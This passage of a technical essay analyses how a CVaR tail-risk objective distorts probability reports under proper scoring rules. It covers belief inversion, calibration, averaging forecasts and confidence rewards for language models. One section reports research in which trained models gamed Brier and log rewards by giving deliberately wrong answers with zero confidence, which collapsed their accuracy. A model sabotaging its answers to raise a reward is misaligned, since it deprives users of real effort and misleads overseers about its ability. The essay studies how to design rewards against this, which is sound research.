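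With n outcomes, the report becomes completely uniform once α is no greater than n times the smallest probability. For two outcomes, this is the threshold 2 · min(p, 1 − p). One very unlikely outcome can keep the report from becoming completely uniform until α is very small, even when all the other outcomes already get equal probabilities. With beliefs 0.7, 0.2, 0.099 and 0.001 and α = 0.1, the best report is 0.33 for each of the first three outcomes and 0.01 for the last, so it retains only the information that the last outcome is unlikely.

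The reported probability also depends on how the question is worded. At α = 0.3, the forecaster with beliefs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives the first outcome a probability of one third. If it is asked only whether the first outcome will happen, it reports one half. An honest forecaster with the same beliefs would report 0.7 both times.

### Why lower stakes do not help

CVaR ranks reports in the same order when a developer multiplies every score by a positive number a or adds a constant b, as the analyst's payment showed. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) lists these two properties, positive homogeneity and translation invariance, among those that make CVaR a coherent risk measure. In the theorem, aG + b is lowest at the same point as G, and the interval depends only on p and α.

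Using natural logarithms or base 2 for the log score therefore makes no difference, and neither does counting one squared error or two (as in the several-outcome form) in the Brier score for a yes/no event. But the constant b must be the same for every outcome.

A forecaster with a curved utility function generally does respond to the stakes. Liu and Saona show that, under exponential utility, smaller payments affect the report in the same way as lower risk aversion. The forecaster with belief 0.8 and k = 9 reported 0.535 under the log score. Dividing the payments by 10 raises that report to 0.675, and dividing them by 100 raises it to 0.781.

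Chambers and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for forecasters with exponential utility. For any proper rule, any upper limit on risk aversion and any tolerance, payments can be scaled down enough to keep every report within the tolerance of the forecaster's belief, and the same scale works for all beliefs.

Their general theorem also shows why the same remedy fails for CVaR. With scores multiplied by a, a forecaster with exponential utility and risk aversion θ reports the q that minimises

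a · G(q) + (1/θ) · D(q, p)

where D is relative entropy, a measure of how far q is from p that is zero only when they are equal. Shrinking a leaves D in charge and pulls the report back to p. CVaR replaces the second term with one that is zero for every belief in the interval and infinite outside it. Within the interval only a · G(q) is left, and its lowest point is the same for a = 1 and a = 0.01.

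Smaller payments don't help with every curved utility function. If a forecaster values a payment at its square root and has no other wealth, dividing all payments by 100 divides all its utilities by 10 and doesn't change the best report. Adding a constant to every payment would change the report, because the square root is flatter at higher amounts.

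## How much of the belief a reader can recover

Suppose that the reader of a report, either a person or another AI system, knows the forecaster's α. Unless the report is exactly one half, the reader can solve the report map for the belief:

p = αr  if r is below 1/2

p = 1 − α(1 − r)  if r is above 1/2

At α = 0.5, a report of 0.6 means a belief of 0.8. But from a report of exactly 0.5, the reader can infer only that the belief lies in the flat interval, between α/2 and 1 − α/2. At α = 0.05, that report fits any belief from 0.025 to 0.975, so the reader can't tell whether the forecaster thinks the event is more likely than not.

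Outside the flat interval, a reader can recover the belief more precisely than from an honest report. At α = 0.05, beliefs between 0 and 2.5% map to reports between 0 and 50%. If the forecaster rounds its report to the nearest percentage point, the reader can place the belief to within 0.025 percentage points, compared with half a point for an honest report rounded the same way.

If the reader's value of α is slightly wrong, the error in the recovered belief is at most half the error in α. A reader who doesn't know α can find it by asking the forecaster about an event whose probability is known. If the forecaster gives a probability of 2/3 that a fair die won't land on six, its α is (1/6)/(1/3), or 0.5.

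### The loss when beliefs are spread evenly

How much information about the forecaster's beliefs is lost to the flat interval depends on how many of them fall inside it. Suppose the beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are accurate, so that events with belief p happen with frequency p. A share 1 − α of them then falls in the flat interval. The formulas below are direct calculations from the report map, not published results.

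The Brier loss is the Brier score with its sign reversed. Its average for honest reports is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6. Any other report r adds (p − r)². For beliefs below α/2, the report p/α is too high by p(1 − α)/α, which adds

∫ from 0 to α/2 of p²(1 − α)²/α² dp = α(1 − α)²/24

Beliefs above 1 − α/2 add the same amount. In the flat interval the report is one half, which adds

∫ from α/2 to 1 − α/2 of (p − 1/2)² dp = (1 − α)³/12

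The total increase is therefore

α(1 − α)²/12 + (1 − α)³/12 = (1 − α)²/12

Inverting the map removes the first term but not the second. The beliefs in the flat interval average one half, so no other single number would have a smaller average squared error.

| α | Share of beliefs in flat interval | Added loss | Removed by inversion | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0033 | 0.0027 | 0.0007 |
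| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0208 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0675 | 0.00675 | 0.06075 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0752 | 0.0038 | 0.0714 |

Inverting the reports removes a fraction α of the added loss, so it helps least when α is small, which is also when the distortion is greatest. Always reporting one half gives a loss of 1/4, and honest reports give a loss of 1/6, so honest reporting reduces the loss by about 0.083. At α = 0.1, a reader who takes the reports at face value loses 81% of that benefit, and a reader who inverts them still loses 73%.

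The 81% also holds for the log score, because integrating the tangent formula over evenly spread beliefs gives the same lost fraction, (1 − α)², for every symmetric, strictly proper rule. But the share left over after inversion depends on the rule, and is 70% for the log score at α = 0.1.

### Why a calibration check can miss it

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the loss of any forecast into three parts: miscalibration, the information lost when different cases get the same score, and the uncertainty that would remain even with all the available information. Recalibration, which replaces each reported value with a better one, can remove only the miscalibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes calibration error as the loss that the best possible post-processing would remove.

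A reader with enough past reports and outcomes can recalibrate without knowing α. If events reported at 0.6 happened 80% of the time, the reader should treat a new report of 0.6 as 0.8. Recalibration and inversion give the same result when the forecaster's beliefs are accurate. Otherwise, recalibration gives the frequency of the event, while inversion gives the forecaster's belief.

A calibration check may not detect the loss in the flat interval. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two equally common kinds of case, in which the event has probability 0.9 or 0.1. A constant forecast of one half is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens in half of the cases, but its Brier loss is 0.16 higher than necessary. A CVaR forecaster with those two beliefs would give this forecast at any α up to 0.2. At α = 0.5 it would report 0.8 and 0.2. These forecasts are miscalibrated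 but add only 0.01 to the loss, all of which is recoverable.

With evenly spread beliefs, the expected calibration error is α(1 − α)/4. It peaks at 0.0625 when α = 0.5 and falls to 0.0225 at α = 0.1. A developer who lowered α from 0.5 to 0.1 and tracked only calibration would think the forecaster had improved, although the added Brier loss had more than tripled.

If the beliefs fall mostly on one side of 50%, recalibration can also correct reports of 50%. Suppose a forecaster gets only questions about unlikely events, and its beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 20%. At α = 0.05 it reports 50% on seven questions out of eight. The beliefs behind those reports average about 11%, so a reader who knows the range of beliefs can read "50%" as 11%. This removes nearly all of the error, but the reader would do almost as well by assuming the average rate of 10% for every question.

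### Readers who act above a threshold

Many readers use a forecast to decide whether to act. Suppose the loss is c if they act and the event doesn't happen, and 1 − c if they don't act and it does. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the forecasts are calibrated, the reader should act when the probability is above c. Making the wrong choice at belief p then adds |p − c| to the expected loss.

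Suppose c = 0.7 and the forecaster's belief is 0.8. At α = 0.5, it reports 0.6. A reader who takes this report at face value doesn't act, but one who inverts it recovers the belief of 0.8 and acts. At α = 0.4, the forecaster reports 0.5, and a reader who inverts the report can conclude only that the belief is somewhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

With evenly spread beliefs and α = 0.5, the face-value reader acts only when the belief is at least 0.85, and so wrongly holds back for beliefs between 0.7 and 0.85. The reader who inverts acts on every report above one half, which means every belief above 0.75. The face-value reader loses an average of 0.01125 per question through mistakes, and the reader who inverts loses 0.00125.

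If the threshold lies outside the flat interval, a reader who inverts the reports makes no mistakes. At α = 0.5, for example, a threshold of 0.1 on the belief corresponds to a threshold of 0.2 on the report. At α = 0.05, the same belief threshold lies inside the interval, and the reader has to treat beliefs of 3% and 97% alike because both produce the same report.

The loss from a reader's decisions, averaged over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, is half the Brier loss. (Flores and colleagues state the result without the half, which is correct if the losses from both kinds of wrong decision are doubled.) The leftover (1 − α)³/12 is therefore twice the average decision loss that a reader can't avoid even by inverting. The log loss puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where inversion works, so a slightly smaller share is left over under the log score.

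### Rankings

Some readers only need to know which events are more likely, for example to choose which of a hundred alerts to investigate first. The report map never decreases, so a forecaster with a fixed α never ranks a less likely event above a more likely one, though it may give both the same report. If beliefs are evenly spread, two randomly chosen questions tie in this way with probability (1 − α)², which is 25% at α = 0.5 and 81% at α = 0.1.

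A common measure of ranking quality, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that an event that happened got a higher report than one that didn't, counting ties as half. For evenly spread beliefs it is

5/6 − (1 − α)³/3

Honest reports score 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The CVaR forecaster's reports score 0.79 at α = 0.5 and 0.59 at α = 0.1. Inverting the reports doesn't improve these scores, because it can't separate cases that received the same report.

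When forecasters have different tail levels, the one with the higher belief can give the lower report. A forecaster with belief 0.9 and α = 0.2 reports 0.5, while one with belief 0.8 and α = 0.5 reports 0.6. Even a reader who knows both tail levels can't tell which belief is higher, because the report of 0.5 is consistent with any belief from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Averaging several forecasts

Combining forecasts is a standard way to improve them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that averaging independent forecasts of the same question greatly improved the Brier score, though forecasts beyond the first few helped less. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes earlier work that combined language models' forecasts by taking the median, the geometric mean, or the geometric mean of the odds.

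Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. The pull towards one half is not an independent error, since every forecaster with the same α has it. Take three forecasters with beliefs 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, and α = 0.4:

| | Beliefs | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Individual values | 0.7, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.875 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Inverting the average report gives 0.85, which is too high, because the inverse formula applies to single reports. The correct method is to invert each report and then average the results. Here that only places the average belief between 0.45 and 0.85, since each report of 0.5 could come from any belief between 0.2 and 0.8.

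If all the beliefs lie in the flat interval, the average report is 0.5 however many forecasters there are. The average is more informative when forecasters disagree enough that some beliefs fall outside the interval. For example, when beliefs about a single event are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, half of the forecasters report 0.5 and the other half report more, so the average report is 0.56 and the reader can at least tell which way the group leans. The median report doesn't show this lean when a clear majority of beliefs are in the flat interval, because it is then 0.5.

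After combining forecasts, forecasters often push the result away from one half. One method, a form of Platt scaling, multiplies its log odds, ln[r/(1 − r)], by a constant. *AIA Forecaster* credits Platt scaling with raising its system to the level of expert human forecasters. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a fixed constant of √3 increased the average Brier loss from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

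Under CVaR, rescaling the log odds leaves uninformative reports of one half unchanged, because their log odds are zero. It also fails for reports just above one half. At α = 0.5, a report of 0.51 means a belief of 0.755, but multiplying its log odds by √3 gives only 0.517. The correct inverse jumps from α/2 to 1 − α/2 as the report passes one half, which no smooth adjustment can reproduce.

### Why ordinary risk aversion is easier to undo

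Chambers and colleagues show that a reader can back out true beliefs from the reports of forecasters with exponential or power utility. The calculation is short for any smooth, increasing utility function u. At the best report, a small change in r has no effect on expected utility:

p · u′(S(r, 1)) · S′(r, 1) + (1 − p) · u′(S(r, 0)) · S′(r, 0) = 0

where S′ is the slope of the score in r. Since the score is proper, the same equation holds with p replaced by r and both u′ terms removed. Combining the two gives

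p/(1 − p) = [r/(1 − r)] × [u′(S(r, 0)) / u′(S(r, 1))]

A reader who knows the utility function knows everything on the right-hand side. For exponential utility and the log score, the equation is the earlier closed form solved for the belief, so the belief's log odds are 1 + k times the report's. Multiplying the report's log odds by √3 is the exact correction when k is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. If a forecaster values a payment at its square root and receives the Brier score plus 1, a report of 0.7 means a belief of 0.757.

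Under a symmetric rule, S(r, 0) and S(r, 1) are equal when the report is one half, so the formula gives a belief of exactly one half. Smooth risk aversion makes the map from belief to report curved, but each report still comes from only one belief. CVaR spreads beliefs near 0 and 1 over a wider range of reports and assigns many beliefs in the middle the same report.

Some distortions unrelated to risk also change reports while still giving different beliefs different reports. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) models a person's report r on a yes/no question as a mixture of their belief p and a default of one half, r = (1 − w)p + w/2, where w is the weight on the default. A reader who knows w can recover the belief as p = (r − w/2)/(1 − w). To estimate w, Zihlmann varied the default by changing the number of categories. People asked whether they would rank first in a group of four gave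 an average chance of 38%, while people asked for the chance of each of the four ranks gave 22% for first place. Dividing this 16-point drop by the 25-point drop in the default, from 50% to 25%, gives an average weight of about 0.64.

Even when different beliefs lead to different reports, the belief can still be hard to recover in practice. At k = 99 under the log score, beliefs of 70% and 80% lead to reports of 50.21% and 50.35%. If the forecaster rounds to whole percentages, every belief from about 12% to 88% is reported as 50%, much as in the flat interval under CVaR at α = 0.24. Two more decimal places would separate 70% from 80% under the log score, but not in the flat interval, where every report is exactly 50%.

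## Rewards with other terms: where the reports collapse

The reports of exactly 50% all came from scores that treat "yes" and "no" alike, but many rewards treat them differently. A forecaster may own shares in the company whose results it is forecasting, a developer may give a language model a bonus for a correct answer, and a tournament may score its entrants against a market price. The honest report still has the best average under all three rewards, but under CVaR reports can collapse to any value from 0 to 1.

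### The flat interval for any proper score

By the max-min theorem, a CVaR forecaster gives the minimax report m, where G is lowest, whenever m lies between the limits of the reweighted beliefs, 1 − (1 − p)/α and p/α. Solving the two inequalities for p gives the flat interval:

αm ≤ p ≤ 1 − α(1 − m)

For beliefs below the interval, the best report is p/α, and for beliefs above it, the best report is 1 − (1 − p)/α, as before. When m is one half, the interval again runs from α/2 to 1 − α/2.

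The flat interval has length 1 − α(1 − m) − αm = 1 − α. The length doesn't depend on m, so changing the reward can move the interval but can't shorten it.

We can find m without computing G. By the tangent formula, S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) = G′(r), so G is lowest at the report whose reward is the same whether or not the event happens. If the reward is higher at every report when the event happens, G is increasing and m is 0, and if it is higher at every report when the event doesn't happen, m is 1.

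The position of m matters a good deal to a reader who takes reports at face value. For accurate beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, direct calculation gives an added Brier loss of

(1 − α)² · [m³ + (1 − m)³] / 3

which is smallest at m = 1/2 and four times as large at m = 0 or m = 1. At α = 0.5 the loss is 0.021 in the middle and 0.083 at either end. But a reader who inverts the reports is left with (1 − α)³/12 wherever m is, because the same share of beliefs shares one report.

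### A constant for one outcome

Suppose the forecaster receives its Brier score plus a constant c if the event happens. *On proper scoring rules and cumulative prospect theory* (Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson, 2018) gives the example of someone forecasting whether a stock they own will rise. The gain on the stock doesn't depend on the report, so it doesn't change which report has the best average.

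Under CVaR it does have an effect. The two payoffs are now c − (1 − r)² and −r², and they are equal at

m = (1 − c)/2

for c between −1 and 1. With c = 0.5, for example, a report of 0.25 pays −0.0625 in both cases. At α = 0.5 the flat interval moves as follows:

| Constant c | Minimax report m | Flat interval at α = 0.5 | Report for belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.625 | 0.6 |
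| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 to 0.875 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 |

A positive constant lowers reports because the owner of the stock is already worse off if it doesn't rise. A lower report raises the payment in that case, so it works as insurance. At α = 0.25, a forecaster with belief 0.8 and c = 0.5 reports 0.25, which implies the event is unlikely even though the forecaster thinks it will probably happen.

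A designer who knows roughly where the beliefs lie can use the constant to move the flat interval away from them. If every question concerns an unlikely event, c = −1 at α = 0.5 puts the interval above one half, so each belief below one half has its own report. This helps much less at α = 0.05, where the interval covers 95% of the range. There, c = −1 gives distinct reports only to beliefs below 5%, while the plain Brier score gives them to beliefs below 2.5% and above 97.5%.

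### A model's confidence in its own answer

The reward of Damani and colleagues, correctness plus a Brier term, is the Brier score with c = 1, where the event is a correct answer:

S(r, 1) = 1 − (1 − r)²  and  S(r, 0) = −r²

Its best expected score is G(q) = q², which is lowest at q = 0. The minimax report is therefore 0, and the best report under CVaR is

max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α)

For a model that gives its answer an 80% chance of being right:

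| α | Best report, Brier score alone | Best report, with correctness | Its CVaR | CVaR of the honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| 0.2 or less | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.64 |

The last two columns refer to the reward with correctness. The drift no longer stops at one half, because a confidence of one half now gives a reward of 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Only a confidence of zero gives the same reward in both cases.

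A developer would notice this collapse more easily than a collapse to 50%. Suppose a model is right 62% of the time and can't tell its better answers from its worse ones. At α = 0.3, the Brier score alone would lead it to report 50%, a calibration error of 0.12, while adding the correctness term would lead it to report 0%, an error of 0.62. The developer might blame a bug or a badly scaled penalty, even though the objective rewards reporting 0%.

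Damani and colleagues prove two results about the average value of their reward. For any answer, a model earns the highest average reward when its stated confidence equals the true chance that the answer is right. When confidence is stated this way, the answer most likely to be right earns the highest average reward. They also trained on the average reward, which reduced calibration error on HotpotQA and on mathematics problems, where it fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

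CVaR weakens the second incentive as well as the first. The best CVaR that an answer can achieve is the square of the report above, which is zero for every answer whose chance of being right is at most 1 − α. At α = 0.2, the best CVaR is therefore zero for an answer with an 80% chance of being right, an answer with a 30% chance, and gibberish, so the model has no incentive to choose one over another. The same happens without the confidence term. A plain reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong also has a CVaR of zero for all of these answers, since wrong answers fill the whole tail.

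### Rewards that never pay for a wrong answer

Could a different reward for confidence avoid the collapse to zero? Tan and colleagues describe a large family of candidates. They write the reward as a pair of functions, f(r) for a correct answer and g(r) for a wrong one, and call the pair strictly non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- Interpretability: f rises and g falls as the stated confidence r rises.
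- Proper scoring: the honest confidence, and no other, has the best average reward.
- Best effort: the average reward for an honest report, r f(r) + (1 − r) g(r), rises with r.

The third condition guards against a model that scores well by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. Under the Brier score alone, this earns the maximum score of 0, while an honest attempt with an 80% chance of being right averages −0.16. More generally, a model can lower its chance of being right to any smaller value by answering with gibberish some of the time. This raises its average score if the honest average is higher at the smaller value.

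The best-effort condition, which protects accuracy, applies to G. If G rises over the whole range from 0 to 1, its lowest point is at 0, so every strictly non-hackable reward has m = 0. Under CVaR, these rewards all lead to the same report, max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α), which collapses to zero confidence.

Tan and colleagues also prove a simple test. A proper reward satisfies a weaker form of best effort, in which G never falls, exactly when f is at least as large as g as the confidence approaches zero. Since f rises and g falls from there, a correct answer then always pays at least as much as a wrong one. For a reward of 1 for correctness minus k times the Brier penalty, the payoffs cross at

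m = (k − 1)/(2k)

when k is greater than 1, and m is 0 when k is 1 or less. The version of Damani and colleagues, with k = 1, has the largest penalty that passes.

The log score never passes on the full range of confidences, however large the bonus for correctness. Adding c to the log score for a correct answer puts m at 1/(1 + eᶜ), which is 0.27 for c = 1 and still positive for c = 100. A designer can avoid this by limiting the permitted confidences. Tan and colleagues tested a log reward with m = 1/203 and a lowest permitted confidence of 1/202, which rules out the hack. Under CVaR, reports with that reward would collapse to the lowest permitted confidence, which is practically zero.

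Their experiments show that models do find the hack. They trained Qwen 2.5, in its version with 3 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA. With the Brier score or the log score alone as the reward, accuracy was below 0.1% on all four. With k = 2, a deliberately wrong answer pays whenever the chance of being right is below one half. On the version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the source paragraphs, accuracy compared as follows:

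| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (k = 1) | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty (k = 2) | 53% | 23% | 10% |

The model trained with k = 2 lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones, which fits the theory. But the result depended heavily on the data. The same reward barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to nearly zero on the other.

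These runs all maximised the average reward rather than CVaR, so their results support the conditions for non-hackable rewards but don't test the drift to zero confidence.

With a reward that fails the conditions, CVaR makes the hack, a deliberately wrong answer, score better than an honest attempt on more questions. For k = 2, the best expected score is G(q) = 2q² − q, which is negative for q between 0 and one half, so an honest attempt scores better only if the best report is above one half. This requires a belief above 1 − α/2. Under the average reward, the hack scores better on questions the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. This threshold rises to 75% at α = 0.5 and 95% at α = 0.1.

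Tan and colleagues also rank non-hackable rewards by whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. One of the more cautious rewards, meaning those that penalize overconfidence more, gives r for a correct answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. In most of their runs, models trained with more cautious rewards were less overconfident, so the choice of reward is useful when training on the average reward. It can't offset the effect of CVaR, because the best report depends on the reward only through m, which is 0 for all of these rewards.

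### Scores relative to a reference forecast

Forecasters often have to beat something, such as a market price, last year's frequency or the average of a crowd. The reward is then the difference between two scores:

S(r, y) − S(r₀, y)

where r₀ is the reference forecast. The second term doesn't depend on r, so the honest report remains best on average. But a forecaster that repeats the reference earns exactly 0 whatever happens, so the payoffs cross there and m = r₀. This holds for every strictly proper score.

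Suppose the market price is 0.3 and the forecaster's belief is 0.6. Under the Brier score, an honest report beats the market by 0.33 if the event happens and trails it by 0.27 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.09. At α = 0.5, the cases where the event doesn't happen make up four-fifths of the tail, so the honest report has a CVaR of −0.15. Repeating the market's 0.3 is better, with a CVaR of 0. At α = 0.8, the best report is 0.5, with a CVaR of 0.04.

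With this price and α = 0.5, every belief from 0.15 to 0.65 produces a report of 0.3. Forecasters with beliefs of 0.2, 0.45 and 0.6 would all appear to agree with the market, although two of them think its price is clearly too low. The forecaster with belief 0.6 would repeat any price of 0.2 or higher, so it would report 0.9 if the market price were 0.9.

All the rewards so far fit this pattern. For the Brier score, subtracting the score of r₀ has the same effect on the report as paying a constant c = 1 − 2r₀ when the event happens. The reward of Damani and colleagues, with c = 1, is the improvement in Brier score over a model that always states zero confidence. The plain Brier score, with c = 0, corresponds to a reference of one half. Forbes (2013), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, similarly describes the Brier and log scores as implicitly rewarding a forecaster relative to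 a uniform baseline. Weighted scoring rules let the designer choose that baseline.

With a reference forecast r₀, G(q) becomes the amount by which an honest forecaster with belief q expects to beat r₀. Grünwald and Dawid call this the discrepancy between q and r₀. It is (q − r₀)² for the Brier score and relative entropy for the log score. A CVaR forecaster therefore reports the reweighted belief with the smallest discrepancy from r₀.

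Both discrepancies give the same report for a yes/no event, but they may give different reports when there are three outcomes. For example, with beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a reference of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and α = 0.5, the third outcome can have a reweighted probability of at most 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for the other two. The Brier score adds the same amount to each of their reference probabilities, giving a report of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.2, while the log score multiplies each by the same factor, giving 0.48, 0.32 and 0.2. The earlier agreement between the two scores on several outcomes therefore depended on a uniform reference.

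Tan and colleagues use the same subtraction to make a model abstain when its chance of being right is low. They present r₀ as the chance below which abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering. For the reward with k = 1, the threshold is 2r₀ if an abstention counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence. With k = 1, G(q) is (q − r₀)², which has the same value at 0 and 2r₀ and is lower in between. To set the threshold at 0.3, a designer would subtract the payoffs of a 0.15 forecast.

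### Why a constant helps with smooth weighting but not with CVaR

Kothiyal and colleagues proposed removing the flat interval by adding a constant to one payoff. In their model, which weights outcomes by rank, the interval arises because the two outcomes swap ranks at a report of one half. Under the quadratic rule, adding 1 to the event's payoff makes the event pay at least as much as its complement at every report. The outcomes then never swap ranks, and someone who values money linearly reports the weight they give the event. No constant can do this for the log score, because its penalties have no limit.

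The experimenter recovers the belief from the weight by finding an event with a known probability, such as a draw from an urn, for which the person gives the same report. The belief equals that probability if no other probability leads to the same report.

Carvalho and colleagues worked out an example with a standard weighting function from cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive model of how people choose under risk. Their score is twice the Brier score plus 2, and they add the constant to the payoff for "no" instead of "yes". A CVaR forecaster with α = 0.708 has the same flat interval as their forecaster when there is no constant, but not once a constant is added:

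| Constant added to "no" | Payoffs cross at | Flat interval, prospect theory | Flat interval, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.354 to 0.646 | 0.354 to 0.646 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.816 to 0.926 | 0.531 to 0.823 |
| 2.1 | nowhere | none | 0.708 to 1 |

In the prospect-theory column, the interval shrinks as it moves, and a large enough constant removes it. In the CVaR column, the interval moves to the end of the range but keeps its full length of 0.292.

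With the constant of Kothiyal and colleagues, the forecaster reports more than zero whenever it gives the event any weight. If the weighting function rises strictly from 0, every positive belief has a positive weight, and different beliefs have different weights. Under CVaR, however, the event's weight is zero until the belief passes 1 − α. At α = 0.5, draws with known chances of 20% and 40% both get a report of 0, so matching a report of 0 to a known probability can't recover the belief. The proof by Carvalho and colleagues that each report comes from only one belief assumes a strictly increasing weighting function, which CVaR doesn't have. A single constant therefore can't make the map from beliefs to reports invertible, though asking twice with different constants can recover more.

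Carvalho and colleagues' extension to several outcomes carries a further risk under CVaR. They give each outcome its own range of payments, so that the ranking of outcomes by payment never changes. To save money, they suggest assigning the lowest range to the outcome that the payer considers most likely. Suppose the forecaster also considers that outcome most likely, with beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 across three outcomes. At α = 0.5, the worst-paid outcome fills the whole tail, so the forecaster's best report gives it a probability of 1.

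## Which randomness enters the tail

In every case so far, the tail has covered the outcome of a single event, and under the Brier or log score the forecaster with belief 0.8 has reported 0.6 at α = 0.5. But developers usually score many questions, and a language model may state a different probability each time it answers the same question. "The CVaR of the score" can then mean the tail of all the scores in one pool, the tail of the total over a set of questions, or the tail of the model's own answers to one question. At α = 0.5, the same forecaster should report 0.79 in one of the pools described below, 0.77 if its reward is the total over 100 independent questions, and 0.8 if only its own answers vary.

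### One pool of scores

Suppose a forecaster answers many questions, about which it has different beliefs, and the developer pools all the scores and averages the worst fraction α. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of pooled tail with a separate tail for each case. The paper studies models that predict costs for planning problems, such as that of an ambulance dispatcher who picks a route each morning and learns only that morning's travel times. Forecasting questions also resolve only once, so a separate tail for each question would need a model of the outcomes that didn't happen, whereas a pooled tail needs only the scores. The paper describes pooling across training examples as standard practice in risk-averse machine learning.

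The best reports follow from the threshold formula for CVaR, which takes a threshold t and subtracts 1/α times the average shortfall below it. For a fixed t, the forecaster can minimise the shortfall one question at a time. If the threshold for the Brier score is t = −s², a report r falls short when the event happens and r is below 1 − s, or when the event doesn't happen and r is above s.

Take s below one half. For reports between s and 1 − s, both outcomes fall short, so the average shortfall is the average Brier loss minus a constant, and the forecaster does best to be honest. For reports above 1 − s, only "no" falls short, and lowering the report to 1 − s reduces that shortfall at no cost. In the same way, raising a report from below s to s costs nothing. The best report is therefore the belief clipped to a range:

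| Belief p | Best report |
|---|---|
| below s | s |
| from s to 1 − s | p |
| above 1 − s | 1 − s |

The value of s is never more than one half, because a forecaster can guarantee a score of −0.25 by reporting one half, so a threshold below −0.25 doesn't help.

To find s, note that an honest report inside the range has an average shortfall of p(1 − p) − s². At either end of the range only the less likely outcome falls short, and the average shortfall is (1 − 2s) · min(p, 1 − p). The threshold formula becomes

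max over s of −s² − { E[p(1 − p) − s²; s < p < 1 − s] + (1 − 2s) · E[min(p, 1 − p); p outside that range] } / α

where E[X; condition] is the average of X over all questions, with X counted as zero where the condition fails. The slope in s is zero when

P(s < p < 1 − s) + E[min(p, 1 − p); p outside that range] / s = α

If no belief is exactly 0 or 1, the left side falls from 1 to 2E[min(p, 1 − p)] as s rises from 0 to 0.5. When α is at most 2E[min(p, 1 − p)], the best s is 0.5 and the forecaster reports 0.5 on every question.

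The left side adds up how much of each question lies in the tail. A question with a belief inside the range is in the tail whichever way it resolves. A question with a belief above 1 − s contributes all of its "no" outcomes, plus enough "yes" outcomes to make "no" a share s of its contribution. The honest report within the tail is then 1 − s. The log score, with t = ln(1 − s), gives the same equation for s and therefore the same reports.

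### Honest in the middle, cautious at the ends

For beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the equation reduces to 1 − s = α. Reports then run from 1 − α to α when α is above one half, and are all 0.5 when it isn't. At α = 0.8, the pooled tail and the tail over a single event's outcome give:

| Belief | Best report, single event | Best report, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
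| 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.988 | 0.8 |

Pooling reverses the earlier pattern. A single-event tail merges beliefs near one half into one report and spreads out beliefs near 0 and 1. With a pooled tail, the forecaster reports beliefs near one half honestly, but gives one report for all beliefs near 0 and another for all beliefs near 1. This happens because a question with belief 0.55 scores badly whatever the outcome, so both outcomes enter the tail in their true proportions, while a question with belief 0.99 enters mainly when the unlikely outcome happens. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, likewise conclude that a pooled tail improves calibration on the worst cases and worsens it on the others.

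Pooling isn't milder overall. For evenly spread, accurate beliefs, it adds 2(1 − α)³/3 to the average Brier loss when α is at least one half, compared with (1 − α)²/12 for the single-event tail:

| α | Range of pooled reports | Added loss, pooled | Added loss, single event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.0053 | 0.0033 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.0427 | 0.0133 |
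| 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.0833 | 0.0208 |

At α = 0.5, the pooled reports contain no information, while the single-event reports still have three-quarters of their value.

For a reader who recalibrates the reports, the added loss jumps at α = 0.5. At α = 0.51, every report lies between 0.49 and 0.51, but a report of 0.51 still means a belief of 0.51 or more, about 0.755 on average. Recalibrating with this information can reduce the added loss to 0.02. At α = 0.5, high and low beliefs produce the same report, so the added loss stays at 0.083.

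### How one question affects another

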